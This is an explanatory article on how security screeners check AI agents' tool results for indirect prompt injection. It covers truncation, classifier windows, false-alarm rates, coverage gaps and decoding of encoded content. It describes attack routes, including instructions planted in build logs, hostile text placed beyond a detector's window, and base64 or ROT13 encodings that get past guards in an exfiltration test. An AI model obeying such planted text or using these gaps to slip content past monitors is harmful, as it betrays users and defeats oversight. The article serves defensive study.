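# Security screening of tool results that cannot be fully inspected

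## What does a security screener see when an AI agent uses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to run commands, open files, search the web and read mail. It chooses each step based on what those tools return. Strangers wrote much of that material, and some of them may have planted instructions in it, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Many developers therefore place a screener between the tools and the model. The screener is a program, often a small model itself, that examines tool results for hostile content. It can judge only text that reaches it in readable form. Some text does not, because the result is too long, other software cut part of it out, or the content is encoded or stored in a compressed archive or an image.

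In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to find out why a software build failed. The agent fetches the build log, which is far too long to read comfortably in one piece. Several programs handle the log before the model does, and what happens next depends on them.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model as tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary (usually a word or a piece of one). The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. When the model requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries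 the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Every tool call adds to the prompt, but a model's context window limits how many tokens it can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Harnesses therefore trim long results. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, its coding agent Claude Code gives the model up to roughly 30,000 characters of a successful command's output directly. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file holding the rest, which it can open or search. If a failed command produces more than about 10,000 characters, the model gets an excerpt from the beginning and the end, and no file. Anthropic mentions verbose builds as a typical cause of overflow.

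The harness in the invented case combines both designs. It delivers the first 4,000 and last 4,000 tokens of the 40,000-token log, with an omission notice between them to mark the missing part, and saves the whole log to a file that the agent can open.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a screener that works in three steps. It intercepts the raw tool result before the result enters the model's context, classifies the content, and applies a policy. The policy may be to block the result, attach a warning label, or quote the content in a way that marks it as data. Most screeners use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case hostile and harmless. The classifier usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold.

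What a screener sees depends heavily on whether it runs before or after the tool result is trimmed. A screener that runs before trimming can inspect the whole log, at least in principle, while one that runs after gets only what the model will get. In the build case, the screener runs after trimming, so it receives 8,000 tokens, including a 1,000-token encoded string that it cannot decode. It examines the other 7,000, finds nothing wrong and passes the result on. The model reads the excerpt and acts on it, perhaps by editing a configuration file or opening the saved log to look for an error in the middle.

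*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) expresses the same loop as a formula. Without a defence, the model receives O = Exec(C), the output of executing the call C. With a defence module P, which processes every output first, the model receives O = P(Exec(C)). The model bases each further step on the user's task and all the calls and outputs so far. A hostile output that gets past P therefore remains an input to every later decision unless the harness removes or summarises it.

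### From planted text to harmful action

P is meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker never addresses the agent but plants instructions in material it reads, to turn it from its user's task. Liu (2026) writes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that a language model cannot separate instructions from data by position alone, so text that a tool returns can redirect it just as text from the user can. Liu assumes that the attacker controls one piece of the data, such as a calendar entry, a product review or a table cell, but cannot change the request, the agent or the detector. A build log fits this description well because it reproduces messages from packages that outsiders maintain.

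Liu distinguishes three goals an attacker may have in planting text: making the agent do something consequential (send money, forward a file, run code), setting it an unrelated task, and distorting its answer to the user's own question. The goal matters for the choice of defence because a system can check what an agent reads and what it is about to do. The second check is called action review.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a component for developers, screens both tool calls and their results. It compares each call with the user's goal before the call runs. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model also requests a bank transfer, the component flags the mismatch. After the call, it examines the returned data.

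Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two separate screeners. A probe scans tool outputs before they enter the agent's context and adds a warning if one looks like an attempted hijack. A second classifier reviews the agent's proposed actions, and Anthropic removes all tool outputs from its input. If a file tells the agent to send credentials to an outside address and the agent complies, this classifier can still block the transmission because the user didn't ask for it.

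A reviewer that sees an agent's tool calls but not their results loses no information when those results are only partly screened, which makes it attractive where much of the content goes unread. However, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up. The reviewer is also poorly suited to stopping harm that involves no suspicious tool call. For example, text planted in a build log might persuade the agent to give the user the wrong cause of a failure.

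### Two error rates and two outcomes

A screener's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of hostile items it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, sometimes by much more.

Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, without any attack, and passed the outputs to fifteen detectors. At its default threshold, PIGuard, a freely available classifier, flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs. It gave one of them, a confirmation that a password had changed, the maximum score of 1.00. When Liu set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% of injected outputs. The best detector in the comparison, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% at the same false positive rate. Liu treats these detection rates as upper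 bounds because they were measured against fixed, published attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would do better.

A task with more tool outputs is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about three and a half tool outputs each. PIGuard falsely flagged 29.5% of outputs, which would stop 59.8% of tasks if one flag is enough to stop a task. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, an agent making 200 calls would have about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

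How much a false alarm disrupts the task depends on how the system responds. Liu assumes that the system either drops the flagged result or halts and asks a human, and counts the task as blocked in both cases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* adds that operators have trouble noticing such failures, because the agent just works less well. According to Anthropic, a mistaken block by Claude Code's action reviewer usually leads to one retry, since the agent is told the reason for the refusal and can look for another way.

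The error rates describe the screener, while two further measures describe the whole system. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It can be much lower than the false negative rate because the model may ignore an instruction that the screener missed, or action review may block the resulting call. Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Yu and colleagues use the common term "utility" for task completion and measure it both with and without attacks. They also divide the attack success rate by utility under attack to get successful attacks per completed task.

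The ratio takes completed work into account because a low attack success rate means little on its own. An agent that refuses to read anything is immune to indirect prompt injection but useless. A ratio can still hide a large loss of work, so the attack success rate and the amount of work completed are more informative side by side.

### Four sets of content

"The screener checked the tool result" is ambiguous because "the tool result" could mean at least four different texts. In the build case, they differ as follows.

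| Set | What belongs to it | Tokens in the build case |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Everything the tool returned | 40,000 |
| Screened | What the screener examined in readable form | 7,000 |
| Delivered | What the harness placed in the model's context | 8,000 |
| Reachable | What the agent received or can still fetch | 40,000 |

Coverage is the share of the agent's content that the screener examined in readable form, and it has two values, depending on which content one counts:

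- coverage of delivered content = (screened and delivered) / delivered = 7,000 / 8,000 = 87.5%
- coverage of reachable content = (screened and reachable) / reachable = 7,000 / 40,000 = 17.5%

The condition "in readable form" excludes the encoded string from the numerator. The screener received those 1,000 tokens, and a log of its activity might well record 8,000 tokens processed. But if it could not work out what the string meant, it had no basis for judging it. The agent may still be able to read the string, because it may be more capable than the screener or have a tool that decodes the string in a second.

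The reachable set is the easiest to forget, and the harness largely determines its size. If the harness had kept no copy of the log and the agent had no other way to get it, the reachable set would shrink to 8,000 tokens and both coverage figures would be 87.5%. The screener would be no better, and the agent would have lost 32,000 tokens that may contain the cause of the failure. Screening the log before trimming it would raise coverage without that loss. If the screener could process the whole log and the encoded string were the only unreadable part, it would cover 39,000 of 40,000 tokens, or 97.5%, though many classifiers accept only much shorter inputs.

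Which of the two figures matters depends on what the agent does next. Only delivered content can influence the model's next step. If the agent then opens the saved log, that is a new tool call, and the screener can check the result, provided the harness routes file reads through the screener. The 17.5% is therefore the small share of the available material that has been screened so far, not the likelihood of an attack.

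Coverage counts tokens, and a hostile instruction can be very short, so 87.5% coverage does not make the agent 87.5% safe. As a rough estimate, if hostile text were equally likely to sit anywhere, and the screener caught a fraction d of the hostile text it could read, it would catch coverage × d overall. With the 82.2% that Horizon-Labs reached in Liu's test, this gives 72% of injections in the delivered excerpt and 14% of injections in the whole log. These estimates are optimistic because attackers choose where they write. An attacker who knows which part goes unread can put everything there, and the detection rate is then zero however good the classifier is.

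### "Nothing found" and "not examined"

A screener that can answer only yes or no must give one of those answers even for text it did not read. In practice it usually answers no, meaning it found nothing, and the harness then treats the unread text as though it had passed. A "nothing found" result is evidence only about text the screener has read, and the strength of that evidence depends on the screener's false negative rate.

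OpenAI's component returns a true-or-false flag, a confidence score and the threshold. It has no value for an incomplete check. Google Cloud's screening service, Model Armor, used to have a similar gap. An older version of the *Model Armor overview* says that an input over the token limit lowers the accuracy of detection, "but no error is returned". Google Cloud now documents three outcomes for the prompt injection filter, which has a limit of 10,000 tokens. The filter reports a match if it detects one, whatever the length of the input. If it detects none, it reports "no match found" for an input within the limit and "execution skipped" for a longer one, with a message that can give the reason.

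A screener can justifiably call a result hostile after reading only part of it, because one hostile passage is enough, but it must read the whole result before calling it harmless.

A third value helps only if the calling software checks it. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the format in which the service reports to other programs, has one field for the overall match state, which is either match or no match, and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. A developer who checks only the match state gets a yes-or-no answer and can't tell whether every filter ran. In addition to "clean" and "flagged", the vendor Airia's *Tool Scanning* has separate labels for a scan that failed for a temporary reason and one that never took place. Airia applies these labels to the descriptions of tools, but not to what the tools return.

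Even a good set of labels may miss half of the problem in the build case. A filter with a 10,000-token limit would report that it had skipped the full 40,000-token input, unless it found a match. The trimmed 8,000 tokens fit within that limit, so if the filter cannot decode the string and does not detect the failure, it will report "no match found" for the whole excerpt. Software can easily detect excess length by counting tokens, but it is harder to recognise that a passage within the limit has gone unread.

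## What happens when a tool result is too long to check?

The build case so far is based on a screener that can process 8,000 tokens at once, but most freely available detectors cannot. Of the fifteen that Liu compared, ten have a context window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and four have 2,048. Agents read far more than that. The 30,000 or so characters of command output that Claude Code passes on directly come to about 7,500 tokens at four characters per token, which would need fifteen 512-token windows.

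Speed and cost explain much of the mismatch. The screener runs on every tool result while the agent waits. According to *Prompt Overflow* (2026), such classifiers are usually lightweight and accept few tokens, which saves time and money. The detectors in Liu's comparison have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models they protect.

When a result exceeds the window, the software around the detector can drop the excess, or it can split the text and check the pieces. Liu ran each detector as its published description specifies, and for eleven of the fifteen that meant dropping the excess. Applied to the build case, the four treatments would give the detector these shares of the text:

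| Treatment of long input | Detectors | Share of the 8,000-token excerpt | Share of the 40,000-token log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 512 tokens, drop the rest | ProtectAI v1, v2 and v2-small, JasperLS, TestSavant-L, PIGuard, Prismor | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Keep 2,048 tokens, drop the rest | Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs, Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| Split into 512-token segments | Prompt Guard 1, Prompt Guard 2 (two sizes) | 100% | 100% |
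| Use overlapping 1,024-token windows | Sheltron | 100% | 100% |

These shares count the tokens that reach the detector, readable or not, so they ignore the encoded string in the excerpt.

### Reading only the beginning

A detector that drops the excess normally keeps the start of the text. With a 512-token window, its coverage of the 8,000-token excerpt is 6.4%. If hostile text is equally likely to sit anywhere in the excerpt, and the detector recognises 95% of the hostile text it reads (its sensitivity), it catches 0.064 × 0.95, or about 6%, of the attacks. A perfect classifier with the same window would catch 6.4%. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens would raise the 6% to 24%, so for long results window size matters far more than the last few points of accuracy.

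The earlier estimate was that a screener as good as Horizon-Labs would catch about 72% of injections in the excerpt, assuming it could read 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens. Horizon-Labs keeps only 2,048 tokens, which lowers the estimate to 21%, and its score does not show that the other 5,952 went unread.

Truncation can also break the detector. Prismor is a small generative model that uses a fixed chat template around the text, and its published instructions say to truncate the whole prompt at 512 tokens. On a long input, this removes the end of the template, which marks where the model's answer should begin. Liu shortened only the text, so the template stayed intact.

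### Checking every segment

The documentation for Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The excerpt yields fifteen segments of 512 tokens and one of 320. The detector scores each segment separately, and the software compares the highest score with the threshold. Averaging the scores could hide a single suspicious segment. If one segment scores 0.98 and the other fifteen score 0.02, the average is only 0.08.

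Fixed boundaries can cut a hostile passage in two. A randomly placed 50-token passage has about a 10% chance of crossing the boundary between two 512-token segments. Sheltron's windows overlap to prevent this. Each 1,024-token window starts 768 tokens after the previous one, so neighbours share 256 tokens, and any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one window. The overlap raises the number of windows for the excerpt from eight to eleven. However, *Prompt Overflow* points out that all such methods assume at least one segment contains enough evidence by itself, so they can miss evidence spread across segments.

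Scanning every segment restores full coverage, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless text of N segments with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, that probability is about 15% for the 16 segments of the excerpt and about 55% for the 79 segments of the whole log. Real errors are not independent, since the segments of one log resemble each other, so the rate for the whole log could be anywhere from 1%, if the detector flags either all of a harmless log's segments or none, to 79%, if it never flags more than one segment in a harmless log.

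Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect on emails. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for planted instructions meant to take effect later in a conversation. It slides a 15-word window over the text in steps of five words and keeps the highest score. They ran it on 500 harmless documents of each length with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The last column below shows the false-positive rates expected if errors were independent across windows, using the per-window rate of 3.3% that the shortest documents imply.

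| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, as expected when windows share two thirds of their words, but they still reach 100%.

DeFuse had not become much worse at telling hostile documents from harmless ones. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set the threshold separately for each length, high enough that none of the harmless documents set it off, DeFuse still caught between 95.4% and 99.8% of the hostile ones. Their remedy is therefore a threshold that depends on length. To keep false alarms on whole documents at a rate α, the rate per window must be

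α_window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% for the whole text, a detector in the build case would need a per-segment rate of 0.063% for the excerpt and 0.013% for the log. The log's rate allows one false alarm in roughly 7,900 harmless segments. A developer needs tens of thousands of harmless segments to check whether a detector meets the log's rate.

A stricter threshold avoids missing many more attacks only if the detector separates attacks from harmless text very well. DeFuse did this for attacks from the generator that had also supplied its training data. On new wordings in 100-word emails, the share it caught without any false alarms fell to 35% on average and varied widely between runs. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injected outputs at its default threshold but also flagged 20% of harmless ones. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 2.1%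 of injected outputs, and screening the log would require a false positive rate about eighty times lower still.

A threshold tuned on one kind of text can also fail on another. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on corporate emails with a median length of 200 words. At that threshold, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of harmless Wikipedia articles (median 979 words) and 83.9% of harmless government reports (median 6,690 words). They attribute the increase to the number of windows, not the subject matter. That explanation looks incomplete, because ordinary web pages had a false positive rate of 17.7%, against 5.8% for the emails, despite having almost the same median length. A few very long pages might account for the difference, or DeFuse might be more likely to flag web text, whatever its length.

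### How detectors perform on tool results

Full scanning works only as well as the detector performs at a low false positive rate, which Liu set out to measure on tool results. Getting reliable labels was the hard part. The clean replay of AgentDojo's tool calls had produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. To get hostile outputs, Liu planted published attack texts in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart.

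Liu first tried the simpler method of labelling outputs by searching for the attack text. But AgentDojo adds line breaks to long passages when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. The corrected main test has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. Liu also ran the detectors on two other benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and Liu added attacks to its product names. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

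A detector's success on one benchmark turned out to be a poor guide to its success on another. All of these figures are for a 1% false positive rate:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
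| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, and neither value was statistically significant. Rankings by false positive rate agreed more, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

Liu attributes the pattern to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which is consistent with its ranking first on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect that attack inside a tool result. Horizon-Labs ranked first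 on both agent benchmarks. Its training data includes documents and tool responses with planted instructions, although Liu's search for exact copies found no attack texts shared with either benchmark.

Liu did not vary the length of the text, so these results do not measure its effect. Window size alone does not explain the ranking, since Sentinel v2 has the same 2,048-token window as Horizon-Labs but caught 20.8% of the AgentDojo injections, far fewer than Prompt Guard 2, which uses 512-token segments. Liu also warns that real tool results, including long documents, are messier than the simulated records. The 82.2% is best read as an estimate of sensitivity for text that fits in the window.

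Some monitors, such as *AgentWatcher* (2026), use a language model to look for planted instructions. A larger model can take in more text, but there is still a limit. Liu tested two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as judges, giving them the user's request and the first 6,000 characters of each output, roughly 1,500 tokens. The judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. Codex's transcript budgets similarly limit what a reviewing model receives.

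### Tests on long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) tests long inputs directly. Its four tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread and drafting a reply. Inputs range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. For each task, it has 100 synthetic documents written with GPT-5 and a second set of real ones, such as papers that a machine learning conference rejected. The model receives the whole document in a single call, so the benchmark does not directly test agents that fetch text in several steps.

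Liu and colleagues also tested whether the position of planted text affects attack success, which matters for detectors that read only the beginning of a tool result. They placed the text near the front, in the middle or at the end and measured attack success on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In code review, success rose from 53% at the front to 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. It rose from 92% to 100% for papers and from 62% to about 70% for emails, and was 100% at every position for résumés. In these tests, attackers who avoided the first few hundred tokens therefore succeeded at least as often, and often more. Assuming that hostile text is equally likely to appear anywhere makes a truncating detector look more effective than it is.

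Liu and colleagues then ran nine detectors on the documents. Seven of them are shown here, with the lowest and highest rates over the four synthetic tasks:

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Hostile documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
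| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |

The results on real documents were similar. Some of these detectors also fail on short text, so length does not explain all of the errors. The earlier Liu paper left what appears to be the same DistilBERT classifier out of the comparison of fifteen detectors because it flagged every harmless passage taken from software README files and two of five plain sentences, such as a remark about nice weather. By contrast, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless outputs on the agent benchmarks, but 41% or more of the long documents here. This increase could come from false alarms adding up over many segments or from the change from short database records to papers and emails, and the experiment can't separate the two.

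Liu and colleagues split documents into segments of various sizes, ran each detector on every segment, and flagged a document if any of its segments triggered the detector. For most detectors, larger segments led to more missed attacks and fewer false alarms, and smaller ones did the reverse. This is expected because planted text makes up a larger share of a small segment, but using small segments also means more segments per document and so more chances for a false alarm. No detector reached a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms at any size they tried.

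Their cleanest evidence on length concerns two defences that are not simple screeners. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that its developers trained to ignore instructions in data. PromptLocate tries to find the planted passage after DataSentinel has flagged a document, so that the system can delete it before the model reads the rest. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, system prompt, attack and model fixed, and changed only how much of the harmless paper surrounded the planted text. These are the attack success rates they report:

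| Text given to the model | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Abstract and two sections | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Full paper | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The last row appears to be wrong, because its values match the averages over all four tasks. The benchmark's separate results for paper review are 0.56 for PromptLocate and 1.00 for MetaSecAlign 8B. If those are the right figures, the rise is steeper than the table shows. There is a rise either way, and the middle row shows that most of it came after the first two sections.

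DataSentinel flagged every hostile paper, though it also flagged every harmless one. The attacks that succeeded against PromptLocate therefore got through because it removed too little of the planted passage or none of it. Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why long inputs weaken defences: the harmless text may dilute the signal, or the position of the planted text relative to the user's instruction may matter. They did not test which is right.

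Longer text weakens some defences but not others. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, took 694 questions with short reference texts and had a language model expand each text to about 4,000 words on the same topic, keeping the sentence that contained the answer, so the questions were the same at both lengths. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the attack success rate with RAGDefender, a filter that compares passages with one another, rose from 52% on the short texts to 81% on the long ones. With a defence that repeats the user's instruction after the text, it fell slightly, from 29% to 25%. With INDIRECT-PIA, a detector that its developers trained on labelled attacks, it was 0% at both lengths.

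The 0% needs two qualifications. INDIRECT-PIA's developers built the dataset that the short texts come from, and a detector tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data. INDIRECT-PIA also removed too much. Against attacks disguised as a natural turn in the conversation, the model answered only 4% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones correctly, compared with 92.5% of the short ones without any attack or defence. Phan and colleagues' result is still a counterexample to the idea that a detector must miss more as the text grows, though they tested question answering with reference texts, not an agent's tool results.

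### Text saved where the agent can fetch it

The second source of gaps is the harness, which may trim a result before screening. Even a screener with an unlimited window then receives only what is left. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists two options for large output. The harness can truncate the output and lose the rest, or save all of it to a file and send the model a preview and the path. The second option preserves all the information, but the model has to fetch it.

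*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a harness that handles long shell output the same way as the harness in the build case, with a notice that gives the full size and the file path. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that cuts more. When an output exceeds 8,000 characters, the harness stores it in a scratch directory and gives the agent a 500-character preview. In the paper's example, the output has 48,203 characters, so the preview holds about 1% of it. A screener placed after this step could check the whole preview and correctly report that it found nothing, while the agent could still read the unchecked 99% with one command.

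A "nothing found" on the first output doesn't cover what the agent reads later. Whether this matters depends on whether the detector also screens the next read. In Liu's model of a deployment, the detector screens every output, including file reads, before it enters the agent's context, so the next read gets its own check.

The rule fails if the harness exempts local files from screening because it treats them as the user's own. A saved web page or build log looks like a local file, but strangers wrote its contents. The harness can avoid this mistake by recording where each saved file came from and passing that label to the screener. Labels can also affect accuracy. Sheltron accepts a label describing a text's source. On AgentDojo, it flagged 28.6% of harmless outputs when Liu labelled them "other", but only 10.6% when Liu labelled them as tool results. On τ-bench, the same change of label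 cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. If a harness stores an output and loses the label, the second check may be less reliable than the first would have been.

A fresh check also has the same token window as the first one. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent may read the end of a saved file, search it, load a range of lines or load all of it, within the harness's limits. If the agent loads 10,000 tokens and the detector keeps 512, the check covers about 5% of the read. In the harness of *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, later code can also filter a saved output or combine it with other material, and the screener receives only what the code prints. The screener can therefore check what enters the model's context, but not text that the script copies into another file or sends elsewhere.

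Screening at each read reduces false alarms. In the build case, checking the whole log in advance covers 79 segments and has a 55% chance of raising at least one false alarm, again assuming a 1% rate per segment and independent errors. If the screener instead checks the 16 segments of the excerpt, and the agent then searches the log and opens a 2,000-token passage, the screener checks four more segments. The chance of a false alarm falls to 18%, and the screener has checked everything that reached the model. The remaining 30,000 tokens stay unchecked, but they cannot influence the agent as long as nothing else uses them and every read goes through the screener.

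So far, the argument for saving tool output to files is mostly convenience. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found two accounts from practitioners and no strong studies, and it notes that a saved file needs its own permissions and deletion policy. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds that the file can contain unredacted passwords and other secrets. For screening, the most useful advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is to record which parts of a file the agent loaded. If the harness also records which parts the screener examined, it can calculate how much of each read was screened and flag any read that the screener did not finish.

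## What happens when content is encoded or embedded?

The screener received the whole 1,000-token encoded string in the build log but could not decode it, so a larger window would not help. Ordinary tool results often contain such material, including attachments, compressed logs, scanned invoices and screenshots. To read it, a screener may need anything from a few lines of code to a password that only one person knows.

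| What the screener needs | Typical content | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| A known decoding | Base64, hexadecimal, escaped text | A web address with `%20` in place of each space |
| A parser (a program that takes a file format apart) | PDF, office files, archives | A PDF invoice, a ZIP file of last month's logs |
| Another sense | Images, audio | A photographed receipt, a voicemail |
| A missing key | Encrypted files | A payslip that opens only with the employee's password |

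One item can need several of these. A scanned letter in a password-protected archive needs a key, then a parser, then some way of reading images.

### Text that a short program can decode

Base64 writes any data in 64 common characters, so that it passes safely through software built for plain text. An encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits and writes one character for each group. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two digits. In these two forms, the sentence "The build failed." looks like this:

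- base64: `VGhlIGJ1aWxkIGZhaWxlZC4=`
- hexadecimal: `54 68 65 20 62 75 69 6c 64 20 66 61 69 6c 65 64 2e`

A search for "failed" finds nothing in either line. A list of suspicious words in base64 would need three versions of each word, because base64 encodes three bytes at a time and a word's encoding depends on where in a group of three it starts.

Decoding is fast and exact, but recognising what to decode is harder. The English word `failures` is valid base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. The 40-digit hexadecimal identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code also decode to bytes that contain no text and look the same as a short encrypted message. A screener therefore has to try decoding each candidate, keep the output if it is readable, and record the rest as unread.

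If the string in the build log is base64 at about two characters per token, it has 2,000 characters and decodes to 1,500, or roughly 375 tokens of English. Screening the decoded text would take only one extra 512-token segment and would raise coverage of the delivered excerpt from 87.5% to 100%.

AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and ROT13 (which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet) among the methods attackers use to get past filters on prompts and model outputs. According to a summary by AWS News Feed (2025), one of AWS's three layers of defense is "zero-tolerance" detection, which treats encoding itself as a forbidden topic. Such a rule works without a decoder, but it also blocks harmless encoded text.

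### Decode-then-scan and its limits

A screener that wants to read the content has to repeat the decoding, because one format often contains another:

1. Identify the format from the content, since a file's name can be wrong.
2. Decode the item, unpack it or extract its text.
3. Scan the output as well as the original.
4. Treat anything encoded in the output as a new item and return to step 1, up to a fixed depth and total size.
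5. Report whatever remains unread, and why.

Suppose a colleague emails a ZIP file that contains a Word report with a screenshot of an error. The first layer is the base64 encoding that mail software applies to the attachment. The ZIP file is the second, the Word report is the third because a modern Word file is itself a ZIP archive of smaller files, and the screenshot is the fourth. A screener with a depth limit of three reads the report but not the screenshot, which may be the only part of the email that matters.

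The limits on depth and size protect the screener. The usual compression method in ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte attachment can expand to about 10 gigabytes. Nesting archives multiplies the ratio. Since the agent waits while the screener works, one such file could exhaust the screener's memory or hold up the task. Antivirus scanners have faced the same problem for decades and use the same kinds of limits.

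A depth limit leaves the innermost items unchecked, a size limit leaves whatever comes last, and a fixed list of formats leaves everything not on the list. A screener that stops after 10 megabytes of a 40-megabyte collection of logs has checked 25% of it. Higher limits take more time and memory and, as with longer text, lead to more false alarms. An attacker who knows the limits can put the hostile text just beyond them. No one appears to have measured how often ordinary tool results exceed such limits.

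Two parsers can also produce different text from the same file. A PDF mainly stores instructions for placing characters on a page and can hold text that the page doesn't display. Office files can hold comments, speaker notes and hidden sheets. If the screener's parser skips comments and the agent's parser includes them, the comments reach the agent unchecked, and neither program reports an error. The harness can prevent this by extracting the text once and passing the same output to the screener and the agent, as long as the agent doesn't later open the original file with another program.

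### A guard that decodes before it matches

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measures how well decoding works when an attacker chooses the encoding, though it tests outgoing data instead of tool results. An agent holds a made-up secret and summarises a web page that contains a planted request to disguise the secret and send it elsewhere. A guard inspects each outgoing call and blocks it if it contains the secret and its destination is not the one trusted host.

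The simplest guard searches for the exact secret. An improved version removes separators, decodes base64 and hexadecimal, undoes reversal, and then searches. These are the shares of trials on GPT-4o in which the secret got out, with 20 trials for each form:

| Form of the secret | No guard | Exact match | Decode, then match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six forms that the improved guard anticipates, including plain text | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
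| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two other unanticipated encodings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.1%. When there are no leaks in n trials, Rahman and Kim calculate the upper end as z²/(n + z²). Here, z is 1.96 and n is 120. The interval allows for chance in those trials, but not for an attacker picking a seventh form. ROT13, one of the oldest and simplest encodings, got past the improved guard every time.

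The zeros in the last row are not evidence that the guard works, because nothing leaked without it either. GPT-4o could not produce one of these encodings correctly in any of ten attempts. It could produce the other when asked directly, but didn't during the attack.

The guard searches for a known string, so it only has to decode the content correctly. A screener of tool results that decodes a planted instruction must also judge whether the text is hostile, and that judgment can be wrong.

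In another respect, the screener has an advantage, because the pages in this experiment asked in plain words for the secret to be sent, however they wanted it disguised. Rahman and Kim gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, only the job of spotting requests to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 30 pages that used the unanticipated encodings. They treat this result as an upper bound because they had told the model what to look for.

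### What the agent can read and the screener cannot

The main risk is content that the agent can read but the screener cannot. If neither can read it, an instruction hidden there is unlikely to affect the agent. An agent can often read more than a small classifier can, because it may understand an encoding without help, accept images, or be able to write and run a decoder.

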